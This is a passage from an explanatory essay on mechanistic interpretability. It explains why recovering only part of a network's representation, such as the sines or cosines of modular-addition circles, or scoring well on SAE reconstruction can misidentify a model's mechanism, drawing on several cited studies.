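cos(wa)cos(wb)cos(wc) − sin(wa)sin(wb)cos(wc) + sin(wa)cos(wb)sin(wc) + cos(wa)sin(wb)sin(wc)

Each product takes one coordinate from a and one from b. The factors cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights belonging to the candidate answer.

Suppose a researcher has found only the cosine coordinates and runs the mechanism with both inputs' sines set to zero. Three of the four products become zero, leaving cos(wa)cos(wb)cos(wc). For 1 + 1, the logits change as follows:

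| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Cosines only | 0.39 | 0.24 | −0.09 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.09 | 0.24 |

The mechanism now outputs 0 instead of 2. The logit of the right answer has fallen, and the logit of 0 has risen from −0.22 to 0.39. A uniform weakening could not cause that rise.

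The other sums go wrong in the same way. If cos(wa) and cos(wb) have the same sign, which happens for 25 of the 49 pairs, the top answer is always 0. For the other 24 pairs, 3 and 4 tie for the top answer. The mechanism is right on the 7 pairs whose sum is 0. It has an even chance on the 12 tied pairs whose sum is 3 or 4, so its expected score is 13 out of 49, about 27%.

| Coordinates kept | Average logit of the right answer | Accuracy |
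|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 100% |
| All but the sine of a | ½ | 29% |
| Both cosines | ¼ | 27% |
| Both sines | ¼ | 26% |
| None | 0 | 14% (guessing) |

Three of the four coordinates are hardly better than two. Without the sine of a, the logit becomes cos(wa)cos(w(b − c)), and whenever cos(wa) is positive the mechanism returns b, so 1 + 1 gives 1. The three coordinates account for 75% of the variance of the embeddings, and a reconstruction score, the usual measure of a sparse autoencoder, would count all of it.

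Treat the two cosines as one component and the two sines as another. On average, each alone gives ¼ of the correct logit, and both together give all of it. Removing either one therefore lowers the logit by ¾ of the total, so the removal effects add up to 150% of the total, while the solo effects add up to 50%. The Shapley values are one half each, just as they would be if the two components contributed equally and independently. However, neither component can add 1 and 1 by itself, and half of the total is a joint term from the two products that pair a sine with a cosine.

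Cleverer later layers or more circles can make up for the missing sines only to a small extent. Like January and November on the circle of months, a and −a have the same cosine at every frequency. The rest of the network therefore receives the same cosines for all four pairs made from ±a and ±b, though these pairs usually have four different sums. Counting the cases shows that any method of reading the cosines can get at most 19 of the 49 pairs right modulo 7, or 39%, and at most 26% of pairs right modulo 113.

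Keeping any single direction of the circle causes the same problem as keeping only the horizontal or vertical axis. If the direction is at angle θ, the logit becomes cos(wa − θ)cos(wb − θ)cos(wc − 2θ). As a function of c, this is a cosine centred at wc = 2θ, and the inputs a and b can change its size and sign but not its centre. The mechanism uses the whole plane of the circle, so a basis for it needs two independent directions in that plane, and any two will do.

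### Transformers trained on modular addition

The formula comes from a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. The network was trained on 30% of the possible pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through these its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

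The trained network places each number on several circles. On a circle of frequency k, consecutive numbers lie k/113 of a full turn apart. Five frequencies mattered (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), one per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

Attention performs some of the multiplication. In two of the four heads, both the attention weight and the information the head moves vary as waves in a and b. The head multiplies the two, which gives products of a's coordinates and b's. The MLP neurons also contain such products. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a polynomial of degree two in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

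Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting frequencies from the network. The five frequencies have ten directions in the MLP layer, a sine and a cosine for each. Removing all ten raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give. Keeping only those ten halved the original loss. In the logits, removing any one of the five frequencies did significant damage, while removing any other frequency did none. These results are good evidence that the mechanism needs the circles, but each deletion removed a frequency's sine and cosine together, so they don't show what would happen if only one of the two were kept.

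This mechanism is now commonly called *The Clock*, and later work on other networks has kept its central requirement. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studies a model that generates a picture of the answer from pictures of a and b. The paper argues that such a network needs both periodic activity and a circuit that forms products of one factor from a and one from b.

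The right basis also depends on the task. For multiplication modulo 7, it helps to write each nonzero number as a power of 3. The powers 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 6, so 3 × 2 becomes 1 + 2 = 3, and 3³ is 6. A network could multiply with a clock if the numbers were arranged around it in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) applies a basis of waves that follow this kind of order to a transformer trained on modular multiplication. Earlier work had used ordinary waves, which follow the numbers in their usual order, and reported that the network used "all frequencies" with no clear structure. Both sets of waves can rebuild the activations, so we can't choose between them by checking whether they span the activations.

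### One circle, two algorithms

We can find both coordinates of every circle and still not know what the network does with them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other gave every token the same fixed attention. Both learned circular embeddings, but the second seemed to use a different algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza.

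The Clock multiplies coordinates. The Pizza averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and then works out the direction in which that midpoint lies. It needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, where the Clock needs multiplication. The two logits are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The Pizza therefore cannot distinguish them, even though their sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite get small logits. Modulo 7, the Pizza's logit for the correct answer is 1 for 0 + 0 but only 0.22 for 0 + 3. The Clock's logit is 1 in both cases.

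When Zhong and colleagues restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. In that network, the logit's gradients with respect to the two inputs also pointed in almost the same direction (99% similarity), as the Pizza predicts. The similarity was 33% in the network with ordinary attention.

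The Clock and Pizza algorithms respond differently to the same missing coordinates. Zhong and colleagues describe a simple Pizza circuit built from absolute values. It gets all 49 pairs right when applied to addition modulo 7. With the sines set to zero, its logit becomes ½|cos(wa) + cos(wb)|cos(wc), which is largest at c = 0 for every pair, so it always answers 0 and scores 14%. The damaged Clock answered 0 for 25 pairs and split between 3 and 4 for the other 24. A researcher who knew the embeddings perfectly but assumed the wrong algorithm would mispredict the ablated model's answer on about half the inputs.

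Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, later disputed how different the two are in practice. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including both designs that Zhong and colleagues used, and found nearly the same representations in those two. In both, the total input to a typical first-layer neuron is a wave in a plus a wave in b, and two directions capture more than 99% of the variance of a cluster of neurons that share a frequency. This held even in the model that Zhong and colleagues had published as their example of a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

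If they are right, the modulo 7 example is less like real networks than it first seemed, because trained networks add the two waves and then apply a non-linear function to the sum, whereas the example multiplies the waves. Recovering only part of the basis can still give the wrong answer in trained networks. A ReLU neuron that receives a wave in a plus a wave in b mixes the two, just as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) does, and the damaged Pizza did worse than the damaged Clock.

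### Number helices in language models

Language models not trained specifically on arithmetic also use circles to represent numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers below 100. They described each number's representation as a straight line plus circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which they call a generalised helix. The period-10 circle encodes the last digit, the period-2 circle encodes whether the number is even, and the line encodes rough size. A helix with all four periods reduces each activation to nine values, one for the line and two for each circle.

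They tested the fit by denoising. In GPT-J, the model they examined most closely, they took a prompt with the wrong first number, patched in the helix's fit for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. They tried every combination of one to four periods. The helix generally did best among fits of the same size, and with all four periods it raised the logit nearly as much as patching in the real activation did. In Pythia-6.9B, the best single period was 100, the best pair was 10 and 100, and the best three were 5, 10 and 100.

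Kantamneni and Tegmark then used the same four periods for other tasks. The table gives the largest rise at any layer. The last column uses the top nine principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
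| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect, more than the principal components do, even though they capture at least as much variance by construction. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix recovers only 66% and the principal components do better, so the model must use something the helix leaves out for that task. Kantamneni and Tegmark also conclude that the model uses the helix for addition and that there may be more structure for other tasks. When they removed the helix's directions instead, performance on addition dropped about as much as when they removed the layer's whole activation.

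A figure such as 66% doesn't show what the model would answer, because it tracks only the right answer's logit, and a patch can raise a wrong answer's logit by more. In the modulo 7 example, leaving out the sine of *a* preserved half of the correct logit on average but made 71% of the answers wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' helices into the helix of their sum, though they suspect that it uses the trigonometric products.

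In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found more of that step in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the same three models. They asked questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using circles with ordinary base-10 periods, and later converts 14 to February. It does this even though it stores the months on a circle of twelve, which one would expect it to turn by six places. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. At layer 18, where the model combines the two numbers, they could not find the circle of the answer month at the position where the answer forms. They could detect it reliably only in layers 22 to 25. A researcher who had found only the month circle would have identified a real feature of the model but would be wrong about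 how it adds.

Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons of layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Zeroing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing the layer's other neurons instead left it at 86%. Each neuron in this model multiplies two numbers, a gate value and a second projection of the residual stream. In about 17 of the 28, the two factors read different inputs on the questions about months, weekdays and hours. For one neuron, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other factor responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5, so their product is close to a logical AND. Someone who has found only the direction that the gate reads would predict no output from this neuron if the other factor's baseline is zero.

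Even a clear period in the activations is weak evidence that the model uses it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every kind of language model they examined, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in text. They then tested whether a linear classifier could recover a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 on embeddings from a transformer. It scored at chance on embeddings from an LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same text, even though the LSTM had the stronger period-10 signal.

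A simplified version of their proof shows how this can happen. A whole number n can be written as 10m + r, where r is its last digit. If the embedding is the single number r + m, it has a clear component with period 10, because r repeats every ten numbers. But m varies along the same direction and hides r. For example, 3 and 12 both have the embedding 3, so later computation can't distinguish their last digits.

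### When partial recovery gives partial behaviour

Researchers often recover part of a representation and find part of the behaviour, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did. This seems to contradict the claim that half of the right basis can give the wrong answer, but it is what one should expect when the missing directions enter additively. The network has to combine coordinates non-linearly within one circle, but it adds the results from different circles in the logits. Losing a whole circle therefore removes only that circle's term.

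Different circles favour different sets of answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both Clock and Pizza networks as having groups of neurons that each favour a set of roughly evenly spaced answers and together single out one. In a network that adds modulo 59, for example, a group with frequency 15 favours answers about four apart (59/15 ≈ 3.9).

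Accuracy can jump even when the logits are perfectly additive. Suppose a mechanism adds modulo 100, using whole circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and each circle adds a term of the form cos(2π(a + b − c)/T), where T is its period. Add the circles one by one, starting with period 10:

| Periods included | Logit of the right answer | Lead over the closest rival | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
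| 10 and 5 | 2 | 0 | 10% |
| 10, 5 and 2 | 3 | 0 | 10% |
| 10, 5, 2 and 100 | 4 | 0.19 | 100% |

Each circle adds exactly 1 to the correct answer's logit. But the first three all repeat every ten numbers, so the ten answers with the right last digit stay tied until we add the circle with period 100.

Starting with period 100 avoids the tie, but the correct answer then leads the neighbouring numbers by only 0.002, which almost any noise could reverse. Adding period 10 widens the lead to 0.19, so with errors of around 0.05, accuracy would instead jump when period 10 is added. Kantamneni and Tegmark show how little error is enough to give wrong answers. A straight line fits GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997, yet adding numbers by their positions on that line gets fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80%.

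Mistakes in real models follow the pattern that the additive sum predicts. With all four periods, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is off by exactly ten in 74% of cases. Removing the period-2 circle from the additive sum cuts the right answer's lead over the two neighbouring numbers from 2.9 to 0.9 and leaves its lead over the numbers ten away unchanged. Similarly, when Feucht and colleagues silenced just two neurons in Llama that track whether the sum is odd or even, probability moved to the neighbouring answers. When they copied the sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model favoured both 14 and 114. They suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds when it reasons about months, which would make the two answers hard to tell apart.

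Zhong and colleagues saw both effects when they reduced their fixed-attention network to a few of its circles. Accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three. But with a single circle, accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between a and b, because the midpoints of those pairs lie near the centre, where the non-linear step within the circle fails.

Once a researcher has a candidate for a missing direction, they can compare its solo and removal effects to see whether it interacts with the known directions. In the sum of four circles, each circle's solo and removal effects on the correct logit are both 1. In the modulo 7 example, the sines have a solo effect of ¼ and a removal effect of ¾.

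## Why good reconstruction does not show the right mechanism

Comparing solo and removal effects can test only a direction that someone has already thought of. Researchers usually judge whether a whole set of directions is missing something by checking how well it rebuilds the network's activations, or how well the network runs on the rebuilt activations. A set of directions can do well on both checks while lacking most of the true features, and a replacement for a layer can do well while computing its output differently from the original layer.

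### Two scores and what they average away

Explained variance measures how closely an SAE's reconstruction x̂ matches the activation x:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. The formula adds squared errors over all directions and averages them over all inputs, so a direction counts in proportion to how much the activations vary along it, whether or not any later step uses it, and a rarely active feature hardly counts.

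Loss recovered measures behaviour instead. The researcher runs the model with x̂ in place of x and records its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_SAE) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_removed is the loss when a fixed value replaces the activation. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the loss with the SAE is 3.3. If replacing the activation with its mean raises the loss to 6.0, the SAE recovers 90% of the loss. If replacing it with zeros raises the loss to 12.0, the same SAE recovers 97%. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that published work uses both replacements and that the results are not comparable.

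Loss recovered also averages over tokens. If a mechanism matters for one token in 1,000, and omitting it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.005. In the example with zeros, that lowers the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The part of an activation with the most variance may have the least effect on behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split the vector for a concept into two parts. They built the first part from directions along which a small change affects the model's chance of producing particular words. This part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. When they swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept's vector, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector. An SAE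 could therefore miss the first part and still explain more than 90% of the variance of these vectors. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

### SAEs tested on features known in advance

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, the same numbers used to make the data. They counted a true feature as found if its cosine similarity with some SAE feature was above 0.8.

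When all the true features were equally frequent, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of those features. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK limits the number of active features for each input, while BatchTopK limits only the total over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

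In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as frequent as others. All four kinds then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

In this design, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active, and the rarest 35% account for about 0.15%. An SAE could therefore miss all of those rare features with almost no effect on its reconstruction score. But if a mechanism multiplies a rare feature by a common one, leaving out the rare feature can change the predicted answer, as leaving out the sines did in addition modulo 7.

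The test is limited because its features are independent, unlike those of a real network. The score of 0.71 is also lower than the 0.85 that the paper's SAEs reach on real activations, so the result doesn't show that a much higher score would be equally uninformative.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones on real activations. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. In the restricted SAEs, they froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from a random start. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how accurately the best single feature detects a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact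 about a word, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.80 of random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.95 of random start | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The handicapped SAEs did surprisingly well. Their features were also nearly as easy to describe in words. With the decoder held within 0.80, they scored 0.88 on an automated test of this, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. TopK's advantage did not extend to real activations, where its handicapped versions were again competitive.

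However, a cosine limit of 0.80 still allows a direction to partly match a true feature. A direction whose cosine with its random start is at least 0.80 can have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.80 with a given feature, which rules out a close match but not a partial one. The results under the stricter limit of 0.95 are better evidence for their argument, because that limit caps the partial match at about 0.31 and the probing and editing scores still fall only a little.

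Training also matters more on some tests than on others. Shi and colleagues point out that the parts the researchers did not freeze still learned from the data. They also cite a test in which a frozen decoder did much worse than trained ones. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) developed this test in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* for the names task in GPT-2 Small, where they could work out in advance which facts about the prompt the circuit uses. The test checks whether editing a few SAE features has the same effect on the answer as patching in an activation from a prompt with, say, a different name. A test tied to a known mechanism can therefore distinguish SAEs that get similar general scores.

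### One direction can hide the rest

Explained variance is most misleading when activations vary mainly along one direction. In many language models, a few tokens have enormous values in a few dimensions, and attention heads attend to these tokens by default. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they examined.

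If w is that direction's share of the variance, the unexplained share splits into two terms:

unexplained overall = w × (unexplained along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The overall figure therefore understates the error elsewhere by a factor of 1/(1 − w). For Qwen-2.5-7B, this factor was about 890. The SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

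The dominant direction also distorts the ranking of features. Delisle and Tan scored each feature by its removal effect, the rise in loss when they set it to zero in the reconstruction. They then trained a second SAE from a different random start and looked for the same features. In the five worst-affected models, on average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

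A feature can have a large removal effect without being a unit of the model. Suppose the activation is (2, 0), and an SAE rebuilds it as (1, 1) + (1, −1), where the second coordinates cancel. Removing (1, −1) leaves (1, 1), but the model's activation had 0 in the second coordinate. Another SAE might rebuild the same activation from (1, 3) and (1, −3). In the four models where Delisle and Tan separated the two kinds of damage, removing only the part of a feature outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the full effect. The removal effects were real, but they came mostly from cancellations that the SAE had introduced.

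To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, the proportion of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction also fell, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but a substantial part remained.

Many published SAEs avoid most of this problem because of how their makers prepared the activations. The unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically 1.02 to 1.05 times the overall unexplained share for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, and it was 2.1 times for Gemma Scope 2. It was 98.8 times for Qwen Scope, but only about 1.03 times once Delisle and Tan left out tokens with extreme values, as the SAEs' makers had done in training.

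### What the missing part does

In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported evidence that SAE reconstruction errors were more harmful than random noise of the same size. Replacing GPT-2 Small's activations with SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than replacing them with random points at the same distance from the originals.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment and got the same result. However, Gurnee's random errors were spread evenly over all directions, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the model is more sensitive to changes that look like real ones. So they also tried random errors with the same pattern of variation as real activations. At layer 6, these did about as much damage as the SAE's errors. At other layers the match varied, but it was generally closer than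 with Gurnee's errors. The SAE's errors therefore do about as much harm as a random mixture of real features would, which means they are not unusually harmful for their size.

The errors are also partly predictable. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs of different sizes on Gemma 2 9B and found that larger SAEs do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. It also found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, and suggests that the other half may be different in kind and may include errors the SAE itself introduces.

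Makelov and colleagues propose a direct test of whether the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct matters to a particular mechanism. They replace the activation with its average over the task's prompts plus the SAE's error on the current prompt. If the model still does the task well, the error contains information that the task needs, even if the reconstruction looks good.

Circuit studies suggest that an SAE's reconstruction error often matters to the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe work by Marks and colleagues (2025), who built circuits for grammatical agreement from SAE features and treated the SAE's error as an additional component. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the labelled features depended on the unlabelled error.

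Ameisen and colleagues (2025) likewise add error terms when they replace a model's MLP layers with learned features. These terms guarantee that the replacement reproduces the original output exactly on the prompt being studied, so the match is no evidence for the features. In one 18-layer model, 39% of the weighted influence in their graphs ran through the error terms.

### A replacement that memorises

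Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders, which take a layer's input and predict its output. Unlike an SAE, which only describes activations, a transcoder replaces a step of the computation, so it can produce the right output by the wrong mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) gives a small example of this, which he presents as preliminary.

The original layer computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly:

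|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is −0.6, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.6. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this layer, with a penalty for using many features at once. Each input coordinate was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly the original neurons.

He then made about 5% of the training inputs the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an additional feature that detects p and outputs p:

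p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

Here λ and b are learned numbers. The ordinary features for the first three coordinates shifted so that they stayed off at p. The original layer processes p like any other input and has no counterpart to the new feature.

The penalty on active features explains why the memorising feature appears. The original solution needs three active features to handle p, while the memorising feature handles it alone. Both give the right output, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer the original solution. Olah found that memorising features require both repeated data and this kind of penalty.

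The two mechanisms give different outputs near p. For example, with λ = 2 and b = 5, the memorising feature has an activation of 1 at p, where p · x = 3, and the transcoder correctly outputs (1, 1, 1). If the first coordinate is lowered to 0.9, the original layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1). The memorising feature's activation falls to 0.8, so the transcoder outputs (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) if the other features stay off. Attribution at p would also be wrong, because it would assign the entire output to one feature, although the original layer uses three independent neurons.

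A layer's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input, shows this difference. For the first three coordinates at p, the original layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising feature's Jacobian has a 2 in all nine entries.

Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians. Calculating them in full would take a lot of computation, so the penalty compares their effects on random vectors, which gives the same result on average. The memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the three repeated coordinates still differed slightly from the original neurons.

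Matching Jacobians is only a partial fix. The transcoder can change its Jacobian by adding features that have large weights but are barely active, which increases the activity penalty only slightly. Also, a network that stores more features than it has neurons probably has interference between features in its own Jacobian, and a good explanation should not reproduce that interference.

Olah also gives a reason to expect the divergence to be limited. Each transcoder replaces only one layer and must predict the real activations after a single non-linear step. If two sorting programs must have the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably running the same algorithm. A replacement for the whole network that only had to match the final output could compute it in far more ways. But the absolute-value layer is itself a single step, so this constraint narrows the range of possible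 mechanisms without ruling out a wrong one. It also applies only to the kinds of input used in training.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets, then simplified the models' internal states by keeping only the main directions of variation or by grouping similar states together. The simplified models matched the originals well on inputs like the training data, but less well on inputs that tested generalisation. In some cases the simplified model failed on new inputs that the original handled correctly.

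### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

One proposed repair is to take apart the network's own weights, so that no separately trained substitute is involved. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, call their method Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Each part that it finds is a complete set of weights for the network, and the parts have to meet three conditions:

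- Together they sum to the original weights.
- Only a few of them are needed to produce the output on any one input.
- Each is simple, which means that it involves few directions and few layers.

The first condition is too weak on its own. A weight of 1 can be split into 5 and −4, or in infinitely many other ways, and the parts always add up to a network that behaves exactly like the original. The second condition narrows the choice. For example, if a single mechanism stores the fact that the sky is blue, deleting it should not change the network's output on a prompt about something else.

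During training, APD estimates how much each part matters on the current input, runs the network with only the highest-scoring parts, and adjusts the parts to bring the output closer to the original network's. The scores come from gradients, so APD chooses parts by additive attribution, which can be wrong when parts act jointly. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the internal activations to match the original network's, since the parts might otherwise reach the same output by a different computation. APD found the known mechanisms in three toy networks, with small errors.

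Removing all the inactive parts at once is a weaker test than removing any combination of them. Suppose two parts treated as inactive on some input contribute +3 and −3 to the output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so they pass the weaker test, even though removing either one alone changes the output by 3. The two parts cancel in the same way as the SAE features (1, 1) and (1, −1).

Shi and colleagues describe a successor to APD, by Bushnaq and colleagues (2026), that adopts the stronger test. It searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts and trains the decomposition to withstand their removal. In a language model with about 67 million parameters, the number of parts in use stayed between roughly 6,500 and 7,000 even when the number available varied eightfold, whereas the number of features in use in transcoders grew with the number available. This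 stability is some evidence that the method finds units belonging to the network.

But the trained decomposition only partly meets the stronger requirement. With a 320-step search, Bushnaq and colleagues could still find sets of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal drastically changed the output. Shi and colleagues note that the method has scaled only to models of about 100 million parameters, and that other researchers have questioned whether mechanisms combine additively in the weights at all.

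### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Another possible repair is to describe the activations more flexibly. If a network stores a variable along a curve, a method limited to straight directions may recover it badly or not at all.

Researchers can test such descriptions with causal abstraction. They propose an algorithm with named variables, then train an alignment map that translates the network's activations into new coordinates and back. Some of the new coordinates stand for a variable of the algorithm. Researchers take those coordinates from a run on one input, insert them into a run on another, and translate the result back into an activation. The network should then give the same answer as the algorithm does when its variable is changed in the same way. The proportion of interventions in which the two answers match is called interchange intervention accuracy.

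This test intervenes on the network, so it seems much more demanding than reconstruction. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task passes on any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
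3. At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why this is possible. If every activation identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated map can assign to each activation the value that the algorithm's variable would have on that input. After a swap, the map can translate the new coordinates into an activation that produces the required answer, so the map itself carries out the algorithm, regardless of what the network was computing.

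Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned in practice, even when the fifth assumption is false. They tested the names task on four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. Flexible maps reached almost perfect accuracy even on untrained models, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on fully trained models. In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, the relevant variables seemed harder to find in the last layer with linear maps, but the difference between layers vanished with flexible maps.

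One reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. That map could memorise the right response to every input, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. When they tested a learned map on names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low, but the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names. Whether a test exposes overfitting therefore depends on the choice of inputs.

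The other reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that whether a network implements an algorithm depends partly on which maps count as evidence. When it appeared, no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly, though some variables need several linear directions. Small recurrent networks do have non-linear representations. Allowing only linear maps may therefore rule out few real mechanisms in language models, although most searches have used linear maps and would probably miss an exception.

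Even a linear map can suggest the wrong mechanism. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a model that chooses a singular or plural verb and has an extra neuron with no effect on the output. A map that reads a direction halfway between this neuron and the number direction can make the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, the second is −3 or +3 depending on gender, and the verb depends only on the sign of the first. Two singular subjects of different gender then have activations (−1, −3) and (−1, 3). Replacing the first activation's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the second's adds 3 to both coordinates and gives (2, 0). The first coordinate is now positive, so the verb becomes plural even though both subjects are singular.

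The two subjects differed in the inert coordinate, and the map moved that difference into the coordinate that the verb depends on. Tests on new subjects would miss this mistake, because gender would shift their activations in the same way. Swapping the whole plane would reveal it, because the first activation would become (−1, 3) and the verb would stay singular.

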